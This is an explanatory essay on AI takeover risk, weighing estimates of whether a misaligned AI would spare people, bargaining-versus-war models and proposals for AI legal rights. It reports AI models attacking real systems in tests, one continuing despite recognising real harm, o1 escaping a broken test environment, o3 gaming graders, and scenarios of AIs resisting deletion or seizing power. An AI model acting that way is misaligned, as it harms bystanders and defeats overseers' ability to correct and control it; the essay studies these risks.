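In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's explanation that Claude believed it was in a simulation without internet access. The models also lacked the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to find out what they could do. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked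 other outside systems. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

A model that attacks a target it believes is imaginary is only doing what it was asked to do. Anthropic therefore edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the situation was real. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 continued to attack, although the model acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic also found that the models never strayed from the exercise, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop.

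The models' behavior looks more like zeal than hostility, because they had no aim beyond the exercise and didn't try to cover their tracks. The edited transcript suggests that zeal can come close to indifference, since the model noticed that it might harm strangers and didn't change what it did. The models that tried to stop may have given strangers more weight, or may only have been more willing to conclude that the targets were real.

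Reckless or dishonest behaviour is rare in proportion to use. Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found attempts to get round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of responses and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%, according to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. A rate just below 0.01% would still produce nearly a hundred attempts per million responses, so how much they matter depends on what the model can do when one occurs.

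### Human failings or alien ones?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think pessimists have misread this kind of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current training methods will give AIs alien preferences, and they cite blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that none of this is alien, because Hitler was human and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They add that the behaviour is rare, as it is among people.

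They are right about the resemblance, and Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail supports them. But the resemblance is only somewhat reassuring. A commenter on their essay points out that a human who became superintelligent might well be a disaster, because people's preferences differ and are often selfish. The third premise of the argument for catastrophe requires only a powerful agent that doesn't care about people, whether or not it learned that indifference from us.

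Barnett and colleagues also object that the pessimists' theory can't be tested, because it doesn't count good behaviour as evidence of good motives. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned, which is possible, but nobody should believe it without a specific reason. This is a fair reply to suspicion without evidence. However, Højmark and colleagues did find a way to test motives. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether it stayed honest, and the late version of o3 mostly did not.

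The same result complicates their claim that "you do get what you train for". Their example is a child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest, who will predictably grow up to condemn it too. In one sense o3's developers got what they trained for, though not what they wanted, because reinforcement learning rewarded o3 for satisfying graders and it increasingly tried to do so.

Lastly, Barnett and colleagues argue that people make technologies safe by releasing successive versions and correcting the faults. They see no sharp line after which this stops working, because they expect a long middle period in which AIs are about as hard to control as Microsoft. The work on blackmail is a good example of this process, since Anthropic found the fault, traced its cause and largely fixed it within about a year. But Anthropic could do this because the fault showed up in a test. A model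 that behaves well whenever it expects to be graded would pass the test, so its developers would not know there was a fault to correct.

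## Would an AI that cared little or nothing about people spare them?

Suppose a model that behaves well only when it expects a grader became so powerful that nobody could grade it, retrain it or switch it off. If its weight on people ($w$ in the formula $U = G + wH$) were close to zero, it would spare them only if doing so barely set back its other goals. Several people have tried to estimate that setback, and they more or less agree that it would be very small. They disagree about whether $w$ would be exactly zero, and about how much a tiny positive $w$ would help us.

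### Complete indifference

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers the case where $w$ is exactly zero and argues that people would die for more than one reason. The simplest is that an AI could burn plants and animals for energy to think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Soares recalls, from a calculation not rechecked for years, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight on the same area for a day. An AI that wanted to settle other galaxies would benefit from even a small head start, because the expansion of the universe is always carrying some of them out of reach.

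Soares argues that the AI would harvest both the Sun and the living world, as long as the living world yielded more energy than it took to collect. He is answering the usual objection that the AI would go to the Sun and the asteroids instead, because they offer far more energy than life on Earth does. Harvesting the Sun would be enough to kill everyone, because a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, would leave the Earth dark and frozen. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival to it.

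Soares compares people with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Horses that are no longer needed for work are still around because some people like having them. Cows have survived partly because nobody can yet turn their atoms into anything more useful, and he thinks their numbers may fall too once laboratories can grow meat cheaply.

Ants are a more hopeful comparison. Many people would like to be rid of them, but exterminating them isn't worth the effort. One commenter on Soares's essay suggests that an AI with a limited number of machines might likewise have better uses for them than stripping Antarctica of life. This gives some reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would hunt people down, but much less reason to think that people would be safe near its building sites, since road builders kill ants without hunting them.

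The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks that an indifferent AI would be most likely to kill people through the by-products of its activity. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would ruin the climate, possibly well before it finished a Dyson sphere, even if it had no intention of killing anyone. It would gain little by using living things as fuel. On Soares's figure, all life on Earth contains about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days, which the Sun emits in less than a thousandth of a second.

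### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, uses a calculation to argue against the view that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth because the solar system offers so much else. Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible take comfort in that view.

If an AI enclosed the Sun in collectors, sparing the Earth would mean leaving a hole for the light that now reaches us. The Earth presents a disc of radius $R$ to the Sun, whose light spreads out over a sphere with a radius equal to our distance from it, $d$. The share that the Earth intercepts is therefore

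$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{6.4\times 10^{6}\ \text{m}}{3.0\times 10^{11}\ \text{m}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

This is less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky puts the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, at 170 billion dollars and calculates that the same share of it is about 77 dollars.

Arnault could easily send you 77 dollars, but you shouldn't count on it, because what he does with his money depends on what he wants. It wouldn't help you much if he gave the money away at random either, because he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of that size, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things a person could spend 77 dollars on.

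Several readers objected that Arnault does give to charity. One put his donations at about 100 million dollars, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point, because Arnault gives to causes he has some wish to support. But the objection shows how narrow the point is. Yudkowsky himself says he is refuting only one step, the inference that Earth is safe because the solar system is large. His calculation doesn't show whether an AI would care about people, which he argues about elsewhere.

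If an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth alone.

### Does an AI have to want everything?

The calculation assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight. An AI that needed only a few gigawatts would have no reason to enclose the Sun. Yudkowsky acknowledges and defends this assumption.

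His first defence is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Customers pay for AI that solves hard problems, and training a model to solve them teaches it not to give up. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested on cybersecurity in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test had stopped the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a second fault that gave it control of the machine running the test, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

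This is good evidence of persistence, but an AI can be persistent without being insatiable. The model's task was to find one piece of text, and finding it completed the task. An AI could be just as persistent in trying to cure a disease and have no use for the Sun afterwards.

Yudkowsky's other arguments address limited wants more directly. A lazy AI might find that building an energetic servant takes the least effort, so it could leave behind a much greedier AI. And if even one of an AI's many wants were open-ended, the limits on the others would not restrain it. He thinks an open-ended want is simpler than one with built-in limits on space, time and effort, so training is more likely to produce it. That last claim is hard to assess without knowing how a neural network would represent either kind of want.

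Limits also come in different kinds. Suppose an agent gets less and less out of each extra unit of resources $r$, so that

$$G = 1 - e^{-r/k}$$

where $k$ sets how quickly it loses interest. $G$ rises towards 1 but never reaches it. If $w$ is exactly zero, this agent still closes the hole in its Dyson sphere, since even a negligible gain is better than none. It would leave the hole open only if closing it were more trouble than the gain was worth. An agent whose goal is completely finished might do the same. But an agent that can never be quite sure it has finished may go on gathering resources so that it can check.

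The same limit on the agent's wants does little for people by itself, but it makes a great difference if the agent cares even slightly about them. Once the agent is nearly satisfied, the last half-billionth of the sunlight adds almost nothing to $G$, so a far smaller $w$ is enough to protect the Earth.

People would also need every powerful AI to have limited wants, or the AIs with limited wants to restrain the rest. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if several AIs shared power and only some wanted rapid industrial growth, the growth would go ahead unless the others prevented it.

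### How little concern would be enough?

Christiano thinks it counts against Soares and Yudkowsky that an AI would lose so little by sparing people. He guesses that killing everyone would gain it between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Keeping people alive would mainly delay the AI, by about a month he guesses, because it would have to build more slowly to keep the planet habitable. That delay is negligible for an AI with plans for distant galaxies, since a month is less than a ten-billionth of even one billion years.

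Yudkowsky's hole in the Dyson sphere falls within Christiano's range, so they hardly disagree about the price. Let everything the AI could achieve for its other goals be worth 1, and let the survival of humanity be worth $w$. At the top of Christiano's range, the AI spares people if

$$w > 10^{-9}$$

An AI that cared about our survival a millionth as much as about everything else would care a thousand times more than this test requires. An equally weak wish to see people dead would be enough reason not to spare them. Christiano concludes that even an AI's faint feelings about people would matter more than anything it could gain from their atoms.

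He thinks people would easily pass a similar test. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and societies spend far more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods that hardly anyone still believes in. He estimates that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than humans are.

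Christiano also argues that because minds are messy, an AI may end up with many loosely connected wants, any of which could be kind. Training also gives it a huge amount of human writing to imitate and rewards it for treating people well. Humans evolved some kindness to strangers even though nothing was aiming for that result. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky replies that human kindness depended on a series of accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others by imagining ourselves in their place. Christiano answers that if ten different accidents each made humans a bit kinder, kindness can't be very hard to produce.

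This seems right for a patient AI, but an impatient one would give up much more by sparing people. If an AI discounts the future at 1% a year, a month's delay makes it lose about one part in 1,200 of everything it wants, nearly a million times more than a billionth. Impatience is one of the reasons Christiano himself gives for expecting deaths. He also mentions AIs that want the Earth in particular, perhaps as a giant data centre, and AIs that dislike people. He thinks that these preferences taken together, and fighting between AIs or during a takeover, are each more likely to kill us than complete indifference. In 2023, he estimated that a takeover would have about a 50% chance overall of killing billions of people.

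A little kindness can also be outweighed by other desires about the same creatures. Another participant in the debate pointed out that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but far more on eating animals. In the test above, $w$ must be the net total of everything the AI would like to do with people, which could be negative.

### Would it be kind to us, or to something like us?

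Soares says that his essay was only about complete indifference, and that he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He doubts that this would help actual humans. He thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Soares's reason is the fragility of value, which people often confuse with its complexity. Human values are complex because a full description of them would be very long, though Soares agrees that an AI could still learn them. By fragile, he means that if a superintelligence pursued something even slightly different, the future would probably contain very little of what we value. He expects an AI to learn many related concepts, such as what people think they want and what their behaviour, including their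 bad habits, suggests they want. These roughly coincide in ordinary life, but they would diverge if a superintelligence pursued one of them to its limit, and developers have no reliable way to make it care about the right one.

One commenter replied that language models weaken this argument. They learn human concepts from an enormous amount of text before developers start to shape their behaviour, which should make it easier to train them to pursue the right one. Soares agreed that people no longer need to worry about an AI that knows almost nothing of humanity, but he compared language models to monkeys, which are good at spreading their genes without having any concept of genetic fitness that someone could train them to pursue. The commenter answered that monkeys can't understand that concept, whereas a language model can understand human values. That is a fair answer about understanding,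 but it leaves open whether training would lead the model to pursue those values or something that merely resembles them in training.

Soares thinks the word "kindness" obscures the same difficulty. An AI that set aside a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of weaker beings might simply grant their wishes, in which case only very careful people would survive unharmed. It would also have to decide what a baby wants, and whether that includes growing up. There are many ways to respect someone's preferences, and Soares suspects that most of them, if carried out by a superintelligence, would leave nobody we would recognise.

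A generous AI might also see a better use for the resources that would keep us alive. Soares says he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same five dollars could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, people with complete control over nature might remove the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their own taste, and the result would be a sort of replica. An AI that was fond of humans might prefer an improved version of them. Even if keeping us alive took few resources, that would not protect us then, because the substitute might take no more and the AI might like it better.

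Christiano thinks this makes a simple matter sound difficult. If you try to help some creatures and they obviously hate it, you try something else. He suspects only a certain kind of utilitarian would keep going. Ordinary kindness includes some respect for what others want to do with their own lives. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to notice that people object to being killed.

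On survival alone, Christiano has the better argument. The fragility of value is a problem for an agent that pushes a goal as far as it will go, and leaving people alone doesn't involve pushing any goal very far. But his answer works only if the AI cares about the particular people who exist. If it cares about smiling faces, or some pattern that human brains happen to produce, it has no reason to ask people what they want. Soares moved slightly toward Christiano's view, saying the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

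### Payment from somewhere else

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if somebody else made it worthwhile. In the simplest case, it might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or for records of human brains that they could use to bring people back. Soares accepts that this is plausible.

A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each can predict that the other reasons in the same way. A civilisation that had kept control of its own AI might offer part of its resources to AIs elsewhere that spared their makers. In a variant Christiano describes, the civilisation runs simulations in which AIs wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and rewards the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare people in case it was rewarded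 for it, since doing so would take few of its resources.

Christiano and Greenblatt both give these ideas some weight. Soares has described one version of them as "mumbojumbo". One sceptic compares them to Pascal's wager, since there could also be beings who would reward the AI for not sparing people. The AI would need reason to think that beings who would reward it for sparing people were common enough to be worth dealing with. Sparing people would take so few resources that even a weak argument of this kind might persuade the AI to do it, but nobody has any way to test such an argument.

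### How many people would a takeover kill?

Greenblatt tries to quantify these considerations. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people now alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. The notes are useful mainly because he gives every input, so readers can see which ones matter.

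He counts changing someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent as death, so an AI that replaced us with improved versions would have killed us under his definition. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

The most important cause of death in his estimate is industrial growth. He thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared slightly or because someone would compensate them. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be impatient, or unable to slow down because they were racing one another. They might also never get round to it, as large organisations often fail to do things that are cheap and slightly desirable. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

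$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.20) = 0.68$$

He also sees a 30% chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive and would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it. He therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 0.72. After adjusting slightly for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity. He adds two other causes.

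| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | A 25% chance, including extinction, that a large fraction die |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is

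$$1 - (0.85 \times 0.96 \times 0.95) \approx 0.22$$

which is close to the 25% that he uses. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the total is

$$0.25 + (0.75 \times 0.35) \approx 0.51$$

The estimate depends heavily on the 85% chance that the AIs would care even a little. One commenter on his notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts that chance at only 10–15%, which raises the chance that industry kills a large fraction of people from about a quarter to about nine in ten.

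The commenter's reason is that if training had gone well enough to give an AI the right sort of concern for people, it would probably have prevented the takeover too. But his own example shows how an AI could take over and still spare people. Suppose an AI loses one point for every person it kills, gains ten for each star it leaves to humans and gains a thousand for each star it uses itself. It will take the stars, but it would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, so it will also accept a short delay to keep people alive. The commenter thinks such an AI is very unlikely. However, the range of $w$ that would allow a takeover but rule out extinction is enormous, because an AI gains so much more from taking control of the universe than from a month's head start.

 

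A figure of 10–15% therefore seems too low, since a little concern could easily survive training that failed in other ways, and 85% seems too high for anyone who doubts the payments from elsewhere. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

In a reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. Levin thinks one that kills about half of humanity is improbable, because people would fight back once the oceans began to boil. They would then either defeat the AI early or lose the armies, hospitals and power grids that keep everyone alive. Levin compares this to air accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

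Levin's overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, is a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. The figure of 89% follows if every takeover falls into the first two groups and the second loses half its people on average:

$$\frac{0.29 + (0.08 \times 0.5)}{0.29 + 0.08} \approx 0.89$$

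On this reading, Levin rules out a takeover that kills almost nobody, which Greenblatt considers a real possibility. Levin's point about resistance is good if people can see the danger coming and still have the means to fight, but weaker if the AIs control the armies and power grids before the heavy building starts.

### The chance of a takeover

All these figures assume a takeover, and its likelihood is a separate question. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of a takeover within three years was high. He said it would be "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

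In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. His estimate of the danger has since risen, mainly because he thinks a takeover is more likely and much closer. He still describes many deaths as "reasonably likely" if one happens, which is compatible with the roughly 50% chance implied by his 2023 figures.

The expected death toll depends more on how likely a takeover is than on the dispute over how deadly it would be. With a 50% chance of takeover, Greenblatt's estimate implies that about 25% of people die on average, and Levin's implies about 45%. With a 10% chance, those figures fall to about 5% and 9%.

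### Alive but powerless

People who survived a takeover might not keep anything like their present lives. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, since that would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take even fewer. A slightly more generous AI might give everyone a long and pleasant life. But an AI with a trace of human kindness could also have picked up some of the human enjoyment of power over others.

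People disagree about how much survival on such terms would be worth. Carl Shulman, a researcher who broadly agrees with Christiano, argued in reply to Soares that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. So he thinks it would be misleading to tell them they will almost certainly die if that isn't true. Soares cares most about the long-run future and suspects that other people would too if they thought about it. Christiano, whose position is in between, once said that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance.

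According to Wells, Christiano said in his Toronto lecture that a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" even if nobody died. That is enough for the argument for catastrophe, whose definition of catastrophe includes a permanent loss of power. The survivors would depend on the AI continuing to care enough to spare them, and they could do nothing if it stopped.

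## When would an AI have reason to fight people, and when to bargain?

An AI that nobody could stop would have nothing to fear from people. One that might still lose to them has more reason to attack, because people could switch it off, but also more reason to hold back, because its attack could fail. How it treats people may then depend more on what the two sides could do to each other than on what it thinks of them.

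### Enemies without hatred

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes how a conflict could grow out of an ordinary business decision. A company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want the replacement, even if it bears the old system no ill will. The old system, like almost any agent with a goal, has reason to resist. If it harmed an executive or copied itself to a competitor's computers, the police and the government would side with the company. A system that expected this would have reason to disable everyone who might act against it, and people who foresaw that would have reason to attack first.

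An AI has more reason to attack people the more it values the future. If it ends human control, it suffers the losses of the confrontation once, but while people keep control, it risks being shut down every year. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) calculates that an AI that values the future almost as much as the present could gain from a confrontation even if shutdown was very unlikely and it would lose a lot in the fight. An AI that cared little about the future would accept the risk of shutdown instead.

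Even an AI that people couldn't shut down would have to worry about the rival AI that Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to build. It could prevent this without killing everyone by seizing the factories that make advanced chips. Most people would then stay alive but would no longer be free to decide what they build.

If a rival AI did appear, people could suffer in a war that wasn't about them. Two AIs at war would both need electricity, factories and land, and the one that left these to people would be more likely to lose. An AI that cared slightly about people might accept a month's delay for their sake in peacetime, but not while an enemy was gaining on it.

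Training could also give an AI preferences about people that lead it to harm them. The models that praised Nazis after learning to write insecure code at least talked as if they had such preferences. An AI rewarded for pleasing users might also come to want, as an end in itself, as many delighted people as possible. It might then drug people or breed them for enthusiasm. An indifferent AI might leave people alone if it could get its energy and metal elsewhere, but this one wouldn't, because its goal requires people.

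### A deal that both sides should prefer

Most disputes don't end in war, because war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model of war, a standard theory built on this idea, to AIs with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours.

Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over a stock of resources, and we call the whole stock 1. If they fight, the AI has a 0.7 chance of winning everything, and the war costs each side 0.1. The AI can therefore expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and people can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The AI should prefer any settlement that gives it more than 0.6. People should prefer any that leaves them more than 0.2, which means an AI share below 0.8. So both sides do better with any AI share between 0.6 and 0.8 than they would by fighting. In general, if the AI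 wins with probability $p$ and war costs each side $c$, both prefer a settlement in which the AI's share $s$ satisfies

$$p - c < s < p + c$$

Goldstein's own version differs slightly because he assumes war destroys a fixed fraction of the stock. If that fraction is 0.2, the range is 0.56 to 0.76.

The AI doesn't need to care about people for any of this to work. It may even dislike them. Suppose it minds people having resources $k$ times as much as it enjoys having them itself. The smallest share it will accept in the example becomes

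$$\frac{0.6 + 0.8k}{1 + k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the smallest share the AI will accept is 0.7. This share rises toward 0.8 as the AI becomes more spiteful but never reaches it, so a deal is still possible unless the AI cares only about people's losses. In the model, a deal is much less likely with an AI that wants to remake people to suit itself, because people would fight to avoid almost any settlement it would accept.

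### Why the deal might not happen

If both sides always prefer some deal to war, it is puzzling that wars happen. Political scientists give two main explanations, and Goldstein argues that both apply unusually strongly to AIs and people.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks its chance is 0.7 and people think theirs is 0.6, the AI will insist on at least 0.6 of the stock and people on at least 0.5, a total of more than 1. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war. There has never been such a war to learn from, and some weapons that work on people, such as germs, would not affect software. People might also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put their chance of victory close to 1. Each side would also have reason to bluff.

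He recognises that an outcome can be hard to predict without the two sides disagreeing about it, because they might be equally unsure. He replies that AIs and people may analyse the same evidence in very different ways. That is possible, but current models learned much of their reasoning from human writing, so this argument seems weaker than his argument about human overconfidence.

The other explanation is that neither side can trust the other to keep its word, and here the main problem is that AIs keep improving. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.7 to 0.95 before the two sides fix a lasting division. By then, the AI will accept no less than 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. People can expect at most 0.15 if they wait, and 0.2 if they fight now, so they fight now. The AI would gladly promise to settle for 0.75 later, since that is more than it would get from a war today. But it would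 have every reason to break the promise once it was stronger, and people know this. If $p'$ is the AI's later chance of winning, people do better by attacking at once whenever

$$p' - p > 2c$$

A rise from 0.7 to 0.85 wouldn't be enough in this example, because people could then hope for as much as 0.25 by waiting.

Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power. He expects AI to produce larger and faster shifts than states do, because more computing power and data make AI systems predictably more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Gradual shifts are less dangerous because the two sides may be able to keep adjusting the terms of their bargain.

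Some of the things people and an AI would most want to settle are themselves sources of power. If an AI agreed to have an off-switch, it would be weaker in every later dispute, and if people let it improve itself a little, it would be a little stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either, and compares them to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives an advantage to whichever country holds it.

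A war could also be hard to limit once it began. Countries at war have often spared each other's cities or refrained from using gas, and they can do this without a treaty because both sides have cities and lungs. Goldstein models the choice like this, with the AI's payoff first:

| | People fight a limited war | People fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
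| AI fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Limited war is best for both sides, but on these figures the AI should choose it only if it thinks people are more likely than not to do the same. That confidence usually depends on an obvious line that both sides could cross but would rather not. Such a line may be hard to find with AIs, because they may have no civilians to threaten and no territory to invade, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein's suggestions include giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, which would at least create a border.

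### Would trade keep the peace?

The bargaining model treats peace as a way of dividing a fixed stock. If people and AIs could also make each other richer, peace would be worth more to both. Optimists often appeal to the law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky explains the law with an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

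| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted and does less work than it would without trade, even though Freedonia is faster at making both.

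The theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with conquest. If Freedonia seized Sylvania's kitchens and had its own workers put in the same 45 hours there, they would make 75 hot dogs, and Freedonia would keep them all. Trade brings it 15, in exchange for buns. A country might not have the workers to spare, but an AI could copy itself. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas. The settlers traded with the people already living there, but they also took the land, because it was worth more to them than what its owners could sell.

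The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that people don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. She was objecting to an argument pessimists sometimes make, that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us just as we don't trade with ants. She listed many valuable jobs that ants could do for people, including spying. We would probably be happy to give ants sugar to stay out of the kitchen if they could understand the offer. People and an AI could talk to each other, so the comparison doesn't show that a great difference in power rules out trade.

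Soares's comparison with horses is harder for the optimist to answer. Horses understood people well enough to work for their keep for thousands of years, but, as Yudkowsky points out, that didn't save them from slaughter once engines did the work for less than the price of the hay. Communication makes trade possible, but an AI would go on employing people only while their work was worth more to it than any other use of the resources that keep them alive.

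Salib and Goldstein think AIs could have reason to bargain with people for a long time, even if AIs became better than people at every task, depending on which resource the AIs were short of. They imagine an AI that only wants to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, steering a repair robot uses computing time that it could spend finding primes, so it may prefer to hire people to look after its machines. People don't need chips to survive, and it can pay them in things it has plenty of, such as vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy, however, it has to compete with people, who need energy too, and it would use less energy by doing the repairs itself. It would then have reason to take over the power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". Since making chips takes energy, an AI that was short only of chips might soon become short of energy.

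The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he considers an AI that gives no weight to people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If people can punish theft severely enough, the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, it steals less so as not to drive them away. If they can do neither, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, so that they can keep producing. And if the AI has no long-term interest in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor escape.

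This is a useful correction to the idea that the strong always take everything at once. But each of Thompson's cases depends on people producing something the AI would be worse off without. The king spares his peasants because he has nobody better to work the fields. An AI with enough robots wouldn't need people's labor, so it wouldn't have that reason to spare them.

### Legal rights for AIs

Unlike horses, people would start out owning the land, the mines and the power stations, and could live on the proceeds as long as AIs respected their property. Salib and Goldstein think AIs are more likely to do that if the law also protects AIs' property.

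At present, they argue, a misaligned AI and the people around it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs:

| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

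Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to delete it. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that an AI under such a threat will pretend to cooperate until it is strong enough to stop. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, according to Salib and Goldstein. People would give something up by granting that right and get nothing in return, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it once it became inconvenient.

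They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies can. Courts couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since there might be no courts left afterwards, but they could enforce many small bargains, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won with a surprise attack.

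That count ignores impatience. Suppose an agent values each bargain only $\delta$ times as much as the one before it, where $\delta$ is slightly less than 1. Even an endless series of bargains is then worth only $3/(1-\delta)$, so peace is better than a surprise attack only if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} > 5{,}000$$

This requires $\delta$ to be above 0.9994. With one bargain a day, the AI must discount the future by less than about 20% a year. With one a month, the limit is about 0.7%. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more bargains were needed, but if the AI discounts faster than these limits, no number of bargains is enough. The exact limits don't matter, because the payoffs are invented, but trade does have to be frequent, and valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

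Even then, war remains possible. If the AI expects people to attack, it still does better by attacking too, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Rights can make peace stable once both sides expect it, but they don't guarantee that expectation. Peace also depends on the bargaining having no foreseeable end. If both sides could see a date after which people's work would be worthless, each would have reason to attack just before it.

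Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence about groups of humans, but humans can't copy themselves or double their abilities in a year, as AIs might. Salib and Goldstein take that difference seriously and would deny AIs any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

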